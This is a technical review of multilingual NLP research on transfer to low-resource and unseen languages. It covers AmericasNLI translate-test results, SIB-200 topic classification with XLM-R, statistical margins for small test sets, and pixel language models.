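Translation into these languages has kept improving. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (Dhawan, Grant and colleagues, 2026) compares systems on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, reported out of 100. The best score for Aymara was 36.2, from a 2023 system by the University of Sheffield, compared with 15.7 for the 2021 baseline. For Guaraní, the paper's own system scored 44.0 and the baseline 19.3. The score for Quechua rose from 30.4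 to 39.5. If the results with Google are a guide, translate-test should benefit from these improvements much more than translate-train.

The mismatch between clean training text and garbled test text also affects translate-test accuracy. With NLLB as the translator, fine-tuning XLM-R on a mix of original and round-trip English, rather than only the original, raised accuracy from 52.9% to 63.1%, about as much as switching to Google did. A claim that a new method beats translate-test therefore needs to specify the translation system and fine-tuning data used for translate-test.

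### Joining a translation encoder to a language model

A translation system's encoder turns a sentence into a series of vectors that represent its meaning, and its decoder uses those vectors to write a sentence in another language. Translate-test uses both, so the classifier can't recover meaning that the decoder gets wrong. In *Self-Distillation for Model Stacking Unlocks Cross-Lingual NLU in 200+ Languages*, Schmidt, Borchert and colleagues (2024) left out the decoder and fed the vectors from NLLB's encoder directly into Llama 3, Meta's language model with eight billion parameters.

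Llama can't use these vectors without some training. Schmidt and colleagues added a layer that converts NLLB's vectors to the size of Llama's inputs, and small sets of adjustable weights inside Llama, and kept everything else fixed. They ran English sentences through both the original Llama and the combined model, and trained the new parts until the two produced nearly the same representation of each sentence. After fine-tuning the original Llama on English NLI, they repeated the matching on the task data.

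All of this training used English text. It carries over to Quechua because NLLB's encoder produces similar vectors for sentences with the same meaning across the languages it supports.

The team tested the model on 127 languages across several benchmarks, using only languages that NLLB supports. The next table shows its NLI results in percent, all with the smallest NLLB model.

| System | AmericasNLI | XNLI without English |
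|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone, zero-shot | 40.9 | 68.9 |
| NLLB encoder alone, zero-shot | 55.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3, translate-test | 52.0 | 78.7 |
| NLLB encoder joined to Llama 3 | 64.0 | 81.4 |

With the same translation model, the combined system beat translate-test by 12.0 points on AmericasNLI and by 2.7 on XNLI. That fits the idea that the decoder loses the most in languages where translation is worst. With a larger NLLB model, translate-test still scored only 50.9% on AmericasNLI, but it beat the combined system on a reading-comprehension test in 122 language variants.

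The 12-point lead probably overstates the combined model's advantage, because Schmidt and colleagues fine-tuned their translate-test model on original English only. Ebing and Glavaš had found a year earlier that adding round-trip English improves accuracy on these languages by about ten points. Their round-trip XLM-R matched the combined model's 64.0%, though XLM-R is far smaller than Llama. Schmidt and colleagues left out translate-train because it requires separate fine-tuning for each language, but Ebing and Glavaš got 61% to 64% with it. The combined model's real advantage on this benchmark is convenience, since it needs no translated training data or translation at test time.

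Most of its ability in these languages also seems to come from NLLB. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the combined system still scored 62.4%. They call the protocol zero-shot transfer, which is correct for the NLI data, but NLLB's encoder, unlike Llama, had already been trained on Aymara, Guaraní and Quechua.

### Results from 2025

Continued pretraining has caught up with the translate-train result of 2021. Simon and Jyothi (2025), in *DEFT-X*, split the adaptation of XLM-R Base into two parts. From unlabelled text in the target language they computed one set of changes to the model's weights, $\phi_L$, and from English NLI data another, $\phi_T$. They then added both to the original weights $\theta^{(0)}$:

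$$\theta = \theta^{(0)} + \phi_T + \phi_L$$

Each set changes only a few percent of the weights, to minimize interference between the two. Before choosing which weights to change, Simon and Jyothi filter out small variations that are likely to be noise. The best version averaged 51.3% over all ten languages without a translation system. An earlier method without the filtering averaged 51.0%, so the filtering made little difference.

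The gains over translate-train are uneven. Aymara rose from 50.0% to 58.1% and Otomí from 36.0% to 44.5%, while Bribri fell from 51.4% to 44.3%. Without a hypothesis-only test, it is unclear whether the new model compares sentences any better. XLM-R Large did worse here than XLM-R Base, reaching 47.6% at best. Simon and Jyothi suggest that the larger model is more biased towards languages with plenty of data, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had found a five-point gain from the larger model with ordinary continued pretraining on English NLI.

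Newer language models, at least small ones, have not solved the zero-shot problem. In *Bridging Language Gaps*, Borchert, De Weerdt and Moens (2025) fine-tuned three models on English NLI. On AmericasNLI, XLM-R Base averaged 36.7%, while two generative models many times its size, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, averaged 37.6% and 41.0%.

They then added a few human-translated examples in each language, taken from AmericasNLI's development set. XLM-R rose to 44.8% with 50 examples and to 48.5% with 250, though the last figure leaves out Otomí, which has too few examples. For the same nine languages, translate-train in 2021 had averaged 50.6%, using almost 393,000 machine-translated pairs. The 250 examples came from the same translators as the test, so they share its spelling and word choice, which helps in languages without a standard spelling. On XNLI, where XLM-R had seen every language, the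 same number of extra examples changed its average by only 0.1 points.

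## SIB-200: topic classification in 205 languages

Comparing XNLI with AmericasNLI gives only a rough measure of the gap between seen and unseen languages, because the two datasets also differ in their sentences. SIB-200 uses the same sentences for seen and unseen languages. XLM-R's pretraining covered 90 of the 205 languages in SIB-200.

### Seven topics, labelled in English

The sentences come from FLORES-200, a parallel collection for testing translation systems. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced it, describes 3,001 English sentences from 842 web articles. The articles come from Wikipedia's sister projects for news, travel and children's books, and professionals translated the sentences into about 200 languages.

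Adelani and colleagues used the 2,009 public sentences. Four team members, all native English speakers, labeled each English sentence with one of fourteen topics or "uncategorized". Their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.44). A vote settled the topic of 1,695 sentences, and the lead annotator decided the other 314.

The team then removed about half of the sentences, including uncategorized ones and those on small topics such as crime and religion. They also merged science with technology and discarded "nature" because it overlapped with science and geography and lowered their classifier's accuracy. That left 1,004 sentences on seven topics, from science and technology (252) to geography (83). These choices made the task easier. In English, XLM-R scores 92.5% with seven topics and 82.3% with all fourteen.

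The other 204 languages got the English labels. Reusing labels is less risky here than in XNLI, because a translator can lose a detail without changing what a sentence is about. The total of 205 counts eight languages twice because each appears in two scripts.

Each language has 701 sentences for training, 99 for development and 204 for testing. Of the 204 test sentences, 51 are about science or technology, so a classifier that always picks that topic scores 25%. That is a better baseline for judging low scores than the 14% expected from guessing at random among the seven topics.

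### Translate-train with human translators

In the setting that Adelani and colleagues call "fully supervised", they fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each language's 701 training sentences. These sentences are professional translations of one English set, with labels from English speakers, so the protocol is translate-train with human translators instead of a machine. As with the human-translated training examples in AmericasNLI, the training and test sentences share their translators' spelling and word choice. The scores therefore do not show how well a classifier would handle text that speakers write themselves.

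In 2023, the team tested zero-shot transfer by fine-tuning XLM-R Large on the English sentences and evaluating it in every language. XLM-R scored 92.1% in English. Averaged over all languages, it scored 75.9% when fine-tuned in each language and 69.1% when fine-tuned in English. These averages weight each language family equally, so Basque counts as much as all 79 Indo-European languages together. Weighting each language equally gives 76.1% and 68.8%.

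The next table groups the languages by whether XLM-R's pretraining data included the language and its script. The means are approximate and come from the paper's scores for each language. The word-count classifier has no pretraining.

| Languages | Number | Word counts, trained in each language | XLM-R, trained in each language | XLM-R, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | about 90 | 63 | 88 | 86 |
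| Unseen, in a seen script | about 110 | 61 | 69 | 56 |
| Unseen, in an unseen script | 6 | 64 | 25 | 25 |

Across all unseen languages, XLM-R averages about 66% with training in each language and 54% with training in English. The difference between seen and unseen languages is therefore about 22 points with training in each language and 32 with training in English. Among seen languages, the transfer gap is only about six points.

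For seen languages, the two protocols give nearly the same results. Fine-tuning on Hindi instead of English raises the Hindi score by less than a point. For unseen languages in seen scripts, training in the language itself adds about 13 points. The five languages the paper classes as Nilotic, a family of East and Central Africa, average 53.7% with their own training data and 34.8% without it. Adelani and colleagues suggest that XLM-R represents seen languages similarly enough for a classifier trained in English to work in all of them. In an unseen language, the classifier has to learn the words for each topic from the 701 training sentences.

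XLM-R was pretrained on Oromo but performs about as well on it as on an unseen language. Its accuracy on Oromo is 62.0% when fine-tuned on Oromo data and 45.8% when fine-tuned on English data. Its pretraining data included only 0.1 GiB of Oromo, although SIB-200 reports that this amount was enough for over 80% accuracy in almost all languages.

Fine-tuning on French, Chinese or Arabic instead of English made almost no difference. The family-weighted average was 69.5% for each of the three and 0.4 points lower for English, the only one of the four whose training text was not translated. This fits what Artetxe and colleagues found, that training on translated text helps on translated tests, but the gap is too small to count as evidence.

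### A word-count classifier as a control

The word-count classifier is a small neural network. Its main version takes as input only how often each word, or sequence of two or three words, occurs in a sentence. It learns only from the 701 training sentences, yet it beats XLM-R in five of the 21 language families when both models are trained in the test language.

| Family | Languages | Word counts | XLM-R |
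|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic-Congo | 34 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 9 | 68.8 | 65.4 |
| Nilotic | 5 | 58.6 | 53.7 |
| Mande | 2 | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| Aymaran | 1 | 55.7 | 52.5 |

In these families, XLM-R performs worse than a model with no pretraining. A large network needs more than 701 examples to learn a task from scratch, and XLM-R learned little from pretraining that helps in these languages.

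If the sentences in unseen languages were harder to classify, for example because of worse translations, the word-count classifier should do worse on them too. It scores about 63% in seen languages and 61% in unseen ones, a difference of one or two points, compared with 22 for XLM-R. Nearly all of XLM-R's difference must therefore come from its tokenizer and pretraining. The control is imperfect, since a spelling error that barely changes the word counts may still disrupt a tokenizer.

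Pretraining on a language does not guarantee a high score, however. Glot-500, a model pretrained on about 500 languages, covers 177 of the 205 in SIB-200, nearly twice as many as XLM-R. It averages 64.2%, weighted by family, and is the best model in only three languages. XLM-R Base, which is smaller than Glot-500, averages 71.0%. Adelani and colleagues suspect the reason is Glot-500's reliance on religious text, which differs greatly from news and travel writing.

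### The same language in two scripts

The six versions in unseen scripts are Tibetan, Dzongkha, Santali, N'Ko, and two Berber languages, Tamasheq and Tamazight, in the Tifinagh alphabet. XLM-R scores between 23% and 27% in all six, which is no better than always answering "science/technology". Training in the language doesn't help, because the tokenizer doesn't pass the text on to the model. (Models that process text as images, such as those of Kesen and colleagues, don't have this problem.) The word-count classifier scores up to 72% on the same sentences.

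Languages with versions in two scripts show the effect of script for a fixed language. In these examples, XLM-R's pretraining data included both scripts, but one of them appeared mostly in unrelated languages. All scores come from models trained in the same language and script as the test.

| Language | Script | Word counts | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minangkabau | Latin | 52.7 | 85.4 |
| Minangkabau | Arabic | 52.7 | 38.1 |
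| Banjar | Latin | 59.9 | 84.0 |
| Banjar | Arabic | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| Standard Arabic | Arabic | 70.9 | 87.8 |
| Standard Arabic | Latin | 56.1 | 44.8 |

Minangkabau and Banjar, two languages of Indonesia, were not in XLM-R's pretraining data. Written in Latin letters, they share many words with Indonesian and Malay, which were in the data, and they score almost as high as the pretraining languages. Written in Arabic letters, they score more than 40 points lower, because the tokenizer no longer produces the pieces the model learned from Indonesian. Arabic loses nearly as much when it is romanized, although it is one of XLM-R's pretraining languages.

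The three main varieties of Persian show the same pattern. Iranian Persian (seen) scores 91.0% and Dari (unseen) 89.1%, both in Arabic script. Tajik, which is unseen and uses Cyrillic, scores 59.8%. The word-count classifier scores between 64% and 67% in all three.

These examples also show that the label "unseen" can be arbitrary for a close relative of a seen language. The paper's table of African languages marks Tunisian, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic as part of XLM-R's pretraining, but its main results table does not. Their scores are between 86% and 90%, so counting them as unseen makes the seen-unseen difference a little smaller.

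### Decision trees for 31 model settings

Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal used SIB-200 to compare four possible influences on a model's score in a language: its share of the pretraining text, its resource class, its family and its script. They tested mBERT, XLM-R Base and four families of generative models in 31 combinations of model, size and protocol. For each combination they built three decision trees: one for all languages, one for languages seen in pretraining and one for unseen languages.

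A decision tree splits the languages into two groups so that the scores within each group are as similar as possible, then splits those groups again. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal took the factor in the first split as the most important one. In 29 of the 31 trees built on all languages, that factor was the language's share of the pretraining text. The dividing line was usually close to zero, so scores depended mainly on whether the model had seen the language at all. Among seen languages, the share of pretraining text still came first in 22 trees. Among unseen languages, where that share is always zero, script came first in 23 trees and family in eight.

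The count of 23 to eight is less decisive than it looks because many of the trees are not independent results. Ten of the generative models are five sizes of Bloom and five sizes of its fine-tuned version, Bloomz. These ten share their pretraining data, and most of them appear under two protocols. For the two models that Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal fine-tuned, mBERT and XLM-R, the first split among unseen languages was by family, between Indo-European and all others.

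XLM-R also doesn't fit the interpretation that a language's presence in the pretraining data matters more than its amount of text. The first split for all languages is at 13.5% of the pretraining text. At most seven languages can each exceed that share, so this split can't separate the 90 seen languages from the rest. The figure may be in a different unit.

The method has two further weaknesses. A tree puts only one factor at the top, even if another would have separated the languages almost as well. The study also tests the significance of each first split on the same scores that determined it. Since the tree has already searched for the largest difference, the result will tend to be significant.

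A follow-up, *Beyond Data Quantity* (2024), compares the sets of tokens that a model's tokenizer produces from two languages' SIB-200 sentences, rather than recording only whether the languages share a script. It also includes the number of speakers and whether people speak the languages in the same countries.

### What else sets unseen languages apart

Seen and unseen languages differ in more than whether the model was pretrained on them, because developers don't choose pretraining languages at random. XLM-R's pretraining data covers 50 of the 79 Indo-European languages in SIB-200, but only two of the 34 Atlantic-Congo languages and none of the Nilotic ones. Unseen languages therefore also tend to have few or no related languages in the pretraining data.

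The gap between languages XLM-R saw in pretraining and those it did not varies by language family. With training in each language, seen Indo-European languages average about 89% and unseen ones 81%, a gap of about eight points. Outside Indo-European, which dominates the pretraining data, the averages are about 87% and 62%, a gap of about 25 points. The overall gap of 22 points therefore describes neither group well.

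In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) studied transfer among 263 languages on three tasks. For topic classification they used 194 SIB-200 languages, leaving out three Arabic varieties whose sentences are nearly identical to the Standard Arabic ones. For each language, they trained a small classifier on mBERT's representations of the sentences, keeping mBERT's weights fixed, and tested it on all the other languages. The table shows average accuracy in percent, grouped by whether mBERT was pretrained on the classifier's training and test languages.

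| | Test language seen | Test language unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Training language seen | 68.3 | 36.1 |
| Training language unseen | 46.5 | 33.2 |

The difference between seen and unseen test languages is 32.2 points when the training language is seen and 13.3 points when it is unseen. Most studies train in English, which is in every multilingual model's pretraining data, so they measure the larger difference. On unseen test languages, scores are similar whether the training language is seen (36.1%) or unseen (33.2%).

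These averages don't account for similarity between the languages, so Blaschke and colleagues also fitted a regression that includes grammar, vocabulary, family relationship, geography and script. With these held constant, accuracy was 26 points higher when mBERT had been pretrained on the test language. This suggests that similarity doesn't fully account for the effect of pretraining. But the regression uses only the 42 languages with complete information, which are likely to be among the better documented. Vocabulary similarity and family relationship also correlate at 0.87, so their coefficients are weak evidence of which one matters.

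Translation quality is another possible confound. FLORES evaluators reviewed a 20% sample for each language and accepted it at 90 points out of 100 (*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, 2024). For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences of the development set. The speakers found no errors in 34 of the Japanese sentences, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. One sentence about police officers asking protesters to move back to the pavement had been translated into Jinghpaw as people giving instructions about houses that blocked the road.

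One person's judgement is a weak basis for comparing languages, and many of the South Azerbaijani errors are spelling errors. But the Jinghpaw translations are clearly bad, and the word-count classifier still scores 64.8% in Jinghpaw, slightly above its average over all languages. Topic labels apparently remain correct despite translation errors that would invalidate an NLI pair. XLM-R scores 62.7% in Jinghpaw when trained in Jinghpaw and 35.2% when trained in English, so bad translation is unlikely to be the main reason for the low transfer score.

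The most direct way to rule out such confounds is to compare different models on the same sentences in the same language. Santali, an Indian language with its own alphabet, allows this comparison. When trained on the task in Santali, XLM-R scores 24.6% and MuRIL, an Indian model that was not pretrained on Santali, scores 23.5%. IndicBERTv2, which was pretrained on Santali, scores 65.5%, although it has about half as many parameters as XLM-R.

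### Adapting XLM-R to African languages

Adelani and colleagues made a similar comparison for 56 African languages by continuing XLM-R's pretraining. They extended the recipe of AfroXLMR, an adaptation of XLM-R to 17 African languages, to cover 61 languages with at least 10 MB of text each.

For 34 languages, most of which had less text than that or only religious text, they produced more by machine-translating over 600,000 English sentences of news commentary with NLLB. AfroXLMR-76 was pretrained on the real and synthetic text together. The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent after fine-tuning in the test language.

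| Model | All 56 | Latin script (47) | Tifinagh (2) | N'Ko (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 60.6 | 60.6 | 56.6 | 70.3 |
| XLM-R | 59.2 | 59.2 | 25.4 | 23.2 |
| AfroXLMR | 68.4 | 69.6 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| AfroXLMR-61 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| AfroXLMR-76 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 26.2 | 22.0 |
| AfroXLMR-76 with new vocabulary | 74.3 | 75.6 | 45.8 | 40.5 |

The average rose from 59.2% to 74.1%. Kinyarwanda is one of the clearest cases. XLM-R, which was not trained on it, scored 48.0%, while AfroXLMR, which was, scored 84.2%. The synthetic text seems to have helped too. Between AfroXLMR-61 and AfroXLMR-76, scores rose from 46.2% to 64.5% for Nuer and from 59.4% to 70.9% for Bambara.

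Ebrahimi and colleagues had gained almost nothing from adding machine-translated text to continued pretraining. Their translation systems were far worse, which probably explains the different result. News commentary is also close in style to part of SIB-200, so the synthetic text may have supplied words for topics that religious text lacks.

The size of the gain is uncertain because AfroXLMR-61's pretraining text included FLORES-200, the source of SIB-200's test sentences, and AfroXLMR-76 builds on the same collection. The pretraining text had no topic labels, but it may have contained the test sentences themselves. The original AfroXLMR predates the addition of FLORES-200 and accounts for 9.2 of the 14.9 points, so most of the gain does not depend on that data.

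More pretraining did not improve scores for N'Ko or Tifinagh until 20,000 tokens were added to the vocabulary. Both scores then rose by almost 20 points, but they remain well below the word-count classifier's.

### The precision of a score from 204 sentences

A test set is a sample of the sentences that it could have contained. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

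$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 75% on SIB-200's 204 test sentences has a 95% margin of error of 5.9 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 1,800 sentences. By comparison, a score of 80% on XNLI's 5,010 test pairs has a margin of 1.1 points. Each SIB-200 sentence is worth about half a point, so a two-point difference between models in one language amounts to four sentences.

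Researchers who prompt a model without fine-tuning it don't need the training set for training, so they can use its 701 sentences for evaluation. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) does this, which would cut the margin of error at 75% accuracy to about three percentage points.

In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with AfriXNLI, a human translation of XNLI items into African languages. They tested two models in 16 languages on random samples of 50 to 500 items. Accuracy took between 200 items (XLM-R in Shona) and more than 500 (XLM-R in Wolof) to settle within half a point. They recommend at least 300 test items, more than SIB-200 has in any language.

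Their advice is reasonable, but some of their reasoning is flawed. They report that small samples overestimate accuracy, as in Yoruba, where the score fell as the sample grew. But the accuracy of a random sample equals, on average, that of the full test set, so the Yoruba decline is more likely to be chance variation among a limited number of draws. Large samples from the same test set also share many items, so their scores would agree closely even if the full set were too small. With 300 items and 75% accuracy, the margin of error is still 4.9 points.

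Comparisons between languages can be more precise than these margins suggest, because the sentences are the same. As *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) notes, SIB-200 gives each sentence the same index number in every language. A sentence whose topic is unclear in English will probably cause errors in many languages, and such shared errors cancel out in a comparison. A paired test uses only the sentences that the model gets right in one language and wrong in the other. If $b$ sentences are right only in the first language and $c$ only in the second, the difference in accuracy and its margin are

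$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model gets 173 of 204 sentences right in one language and 162 in another, a difference of 5.4 points. Treating the two results as independent gives a margin of 7.4 points, so the difference could be chance. If the model gets the same 158 sentences right in both languages, then $b = 15$ and $c = 4$, and the margin shrinks to 4.1 points, which makes the same two scores good evidence of a real difference. The second calculation requires the answers to individual sentences, so readers can't do it from a table of accuracies.

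For averages over many languages, wrongly treating the 204 sentences in 110 languages as 22,440 independent items would instead make the margin far too small. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), which tests conversations in ten languages, deals with this by resampling. It draws a random set of source conversations, allowing repeats, applies the same set to all ten languages, and recalculates the results. It does this 10,000 times and takes the margin from the spread of the results. The same procedure would work for SIB-200's sentences.

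Such a margin covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test sentences. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) separate this variation from differences between languages and between repeated runs of a model. For four models answering questions in the languages of XQuAD, the standard deviation was 5 to 12 F1 points between languages, about one point or less between resampled test sets, and under one point between runs. An average score therefore depends much more on which languages it includes than on which questions.

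XLM-R's scores on SIB-200's unseen languages vary even more, from 23% to 90% with training in each language. Almost all of these languages are ones for which Meta could find professional translators, so they are not a random sample of the world's unseen languages. The gap from seen languages is probably larger for the thousands of languages outside FLORES-200.

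## Pixel language models: a controlled test of unseen languages and scripts

The Santali comparison tested published models on the same sentences, but the models differed in more than their pretraining languages. In October 2026, Kesen and colleagues ran a more controlled test by pretraining a family of small models that differ mainly in which languages they cover. Greek, for example, is in the pretraining data of one model but not another.

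### Text as images

These models have no tokenizer. Software draws the text as a strip 16 pixels high and cuts it into squares, each usually holding two characters. During pretraining, a quarter of the squares are hidden, and the network learns to reconstruct their pixels from the rest. For fine-tuning, a classifier replaces the part that reconstructs pixels. The network can process any character that a font can draw, so there are no unknown tokens.

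*Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced a pixel language model pretrained mostly on English and tested it in 14 scripts. In *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025), Kesen, Lotz and colleagues pretrained one on English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese and compared it with an English-only pixel model. In Tamil, whose script was new to both models, the multilingual model had an F1 score of 64.5 on SIB-200, compared with 39.7 for the English-only model.

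That comparison was flawed because the English-only model had trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books ten times over, while the new model had trained once on web text with about ten times as many different examples. In 2026, Kesen and colleagues pretrained both kinds of model again on equal amounts of text from the same source. The Tamil gain shrank from 24.8 points to 4.0. The average gain fell from 10.9 points to 4.8 across the twelve languages that both papers tested in scripts new to the four-language model. Much of the apparent benefit of multilingual pretraining probably came from the better text.

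### Six models

The smallest multilingual model in the 2026 study again covers English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. One eight-language model adds Spanish, Danish, Finnish and Turkish, which all use the Latin script. Another instead adds Greek, Thai, Korean and Arabic, each in a new script. A sixteen-language model covers all of these plus Vietnamese, Persian, Bengali and Hebrew. These models have 86 million parameters, and a larger version of the sixteen-language model has 307 million.

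Each language has about 7.5 billion squares of text, which the model goes through about four times, no matter how many other languages it is trained on. Adding languages therefore doesn't reduce the training for each of the others, as it ordinarily would. The exception is the sixth model, which is trained only on English. It has as much text in total as the four-language model, and so four times as much English as that model.

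Published models such as mBERT and XLM-R differ in size, tokenizer, training text and languages, so a difference between their scores has many possible causes. These pixel models differ in little except the languages they were pretrained on.

Kesen and colleagues fine-tuned and tested the models separately in each of 77 SIB-200 languages, most of them low-resource. They divided these into the 16 pretraining languages, 41 unseen languages in seen scripts, and 20 unseen languages in unseen scripts. The table gives average F1 scores. Random guessing among the seven topics would score about 14.

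| Model | 16 pretraining languages | 41 unseen, seen scripts | 20 unseen scripts | All 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 54.4 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| 4 languages | 62.6 | 56.2 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 languages, Latin script added | 65.8 | 58.6 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 8 languages, new scripts added | 69.7 | 57.5 | 52.1 | 58.6 |
| 16 languages | 79.4 | 60.6 | 50.5 | 61.9 |
| 16 languages, larger network | 82.4 | 62.9 | 53.0 | 64.4 |
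| XLM-R Base | 87.4 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 65.4 |

The headings apply only to the sixteen-language models. For the English-only model, fifteen of the sixteen "pretraining" languages are unseen, and the first column rises from 54.4 to 79.4 mainly because the pretraining data includes progressively more of these languages.

### What inclusion in pretraining is worth

The two eight-language models can serve as controls for each other. They are the same size and were pretrained on the same amount of text, but each includes four languages that the other lacks.

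| Languages | Average F1, model that includes them | Average F1, model that does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Danish, Finnish, Turkish | 82.0 | 64.7 | 17 |
| Greek, Thai, Korean, Arabic | 78.6 | 49.7 | 29 |

Including a language in pretraining adds about 17 points for the first four languages and 29 for the second four. Both models were tested on the same sentences, so neither the difficulty of a language nor the quality of its translation can explain the difference. Kesen and colleagues pretrained each model only once, so small differences between models could be chance, but the gain is at least 15 points in all eight languages.

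The reason the second group gains more is less certain. Its languages use new scripts, but Thai and Korean also differ more from English than Spanish and Danish do.

Unseen languages also score higher when the pretraining data includes a close relative in the same script. Estonian (related to Finnish) rose from 58.4 to 69.4, Faroese (related to Danish) from 58.2 to 69.7, and North Azerbaijani (related to Turkish) from 62.7 to 75.5. The average over all 24 unseen languages in Latin script rose from 57.7 to 62.3. Egyptian Arabic rose from 45.6 to 75.8 when Standard Arabic was in the pretraining data, while the other seven unseen languages in Arabic script rose from 42.2 to 48.7 on average.

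A language gains little from sharing a script with a pretraining language unless the two also share vocabulary. Hebrew scored 67.1 with the sixteen-language model, the first of the small models to include it, and no more than 39 with any of the others. Yiddish, a Germanic language written in the Hebrew alphabet, scored only 39.5 with that model, compared with 37.0 with the English-only one. Similarly, Assamese, a close relative of Bengali, scored about 11 points higher with the model that added Bengali than with the eight-language models. Meitei, which is unrelated to Bengali but also written in its script, scored about five points higher.

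### Unseen scripts hardly move

In the twenty languages with unseen scripts, the average stayed between 50 and 54 for all six models. Pretraining on four languages instead of one raised it by 3.3 points. Nearly one of those points came from Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Adding more languages brought no further gain, and the sixteen-language model did worse than the four-language one.

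Kesen and colleagues conclude that a larger network helps only with seen languages and scripts. The SIB-200 scores support this less clearly than the dependency parsing scores do. On SIB-200, the larger network gained 2.5 points in unseen scripts, about as much as in the other two groups, although this only brought it back to the level of the four-language model. In dependency parsing, where the model works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, the larger network gained two points in pretraining languages and lost two in unseen scripts. Each model was pretrained only once, so differences this small could also be due to chance variation between runs.

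Including more languages also lowers scores on some of them. English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese average 84.2 on SIB-200 with the four-language model and 80.9 with the sixteen-language one. Conneau and colleagues found the same effect in their own models and called it the "curse of multilinguality". Adding languages to the pixel models doesn't reduce the amount of text for each one, so the drop most likely comes from more languages sharing a network of the same size. The larger network raised the average to 84.7.

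The gap between seen and unseen languages persists without a tokenizer. The larger sixteen-language model averages 82.4 in its pretraining languages and 59.7 in the other 61, a gap of 22.7 points. XLM-R has a similar gap of 22 points over all 205 languages, though the two figures cover different sets of languages.

### Why XNLI shows a smaller effect

On SIB-200, XLM-R Base averages 65.4 and the larger pixel model 64.4, a gap of one point. On XNLI the gap is about four points, 79.1% to 75.0%. The two averages cover very different languages and come from models fine-tuned on different amounts of data.

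Nine of XNLI's fifteen languages are among the pixel model's sixteen pretraining languages. The other six (Bulgarian, French, German, Russian, Swahili and Urdu) use scripts that the model had seen, so XNLI doesn't test unseen scripts. Kesen and colleagues also used translate-train-all, which gave the model 392,702 fine-tuning examples in each language, compared with 701 on SIB-200. After that much fine-tuning, none of the fifteen languages is new to the model, so the scores can't measure how well it would do in a new language.

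Pretraining on a language still has some effect. The larger pixel model averages 77.9% in the nine languages it was pretrained on and 70.8% in the other six, a difference of 7.2 points before rounding. XLM-R, which was pretrained on all fifteen, scores 1.6 points lower in the same six, so they are only slightly harder. The pixel model falls furthest behind XLM-R in Swahili and Urdu, by 10.6 and 12.8 points.

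Between the two eight-language models, the effect is much smaller on XNLI than on SIB-200. The next table lists the five added languages that are in both benchmarks and how many points the model that includes each language leads the other by.

| Language | SIB-200 (F1) | XNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 34.3 | 9.3 |
| Thai | 32.0 | 19.4 |
| Arabic | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 3.0 |
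| Turkish | 15.5 | 7.3 |
| Mean | 24.9 | 10.2 |

The scales are not equivalent, since guessing scores 33% on XNLI, and the tasks differ. But Kesen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern within a single task, which was to identify names in Indian-language texts. The four-language model's lead over the English-only one was largest with the smallest training set, of 1,024 examples. With the full Tamil and Telugu training sets, of about half a million sentences each, the two models were level.

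### Languages that no model had seen

For a fairer comparison with XLM-R, Kesen and colleagues selected 26 combinations of language and script that were unseen for every model. In scripts that the other models had seen, they kept only languages whose grammar and other features are far from those of the models' pretraining languages. Some combinations, such as Standard Arabic in Latin letters, are unseen only as combinations.

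Thirteen of the 26 languages use the Latin script, and six use N'Ko, Tifinagh, Tibetan or Ol Chiki (the alphabet of Santali), which were new to all the models. The table gives the average scores for each group. The last column gives the accuracy of the word-count classifier from Adelani and colleagues.

| Languages | XLM-R Base (F1) | English-only pixel model (F1) | 16-language pixel model (F1) | Word counts (accuracy) |
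|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 in Latin script | 41.5 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| 6 in scripts new to all models | 16.3 | 48.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 |

The pixel models do far better than XLM-R in the four new scripts, where XLM-R performs close to random guessing because its tokenizer turns most characters into unknown tokens.

The English-only pixel model does at least as well as the sixteen-language one in both groups, so pixel models don't need multilingual pretraining for this result. The result is still not good in absolute terms. In the new scripts, both pixel models score well below a classifier that only counts words. F1 tends to be a few points lower than accuracy at this level, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of 15 points or more.

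The 16-point lead over XLM-R in Latin script is harder to interpret. Kesen and colleagues attribute it to XLM-R's vocabulary, which splits words in distant languages badly. But mBERT also has a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. On the twelve of these languages where the models can be compared, mBERT averages 55.2, compared with 40.5 for XLM-R and 57.1 for the sixteen-language pixel model.

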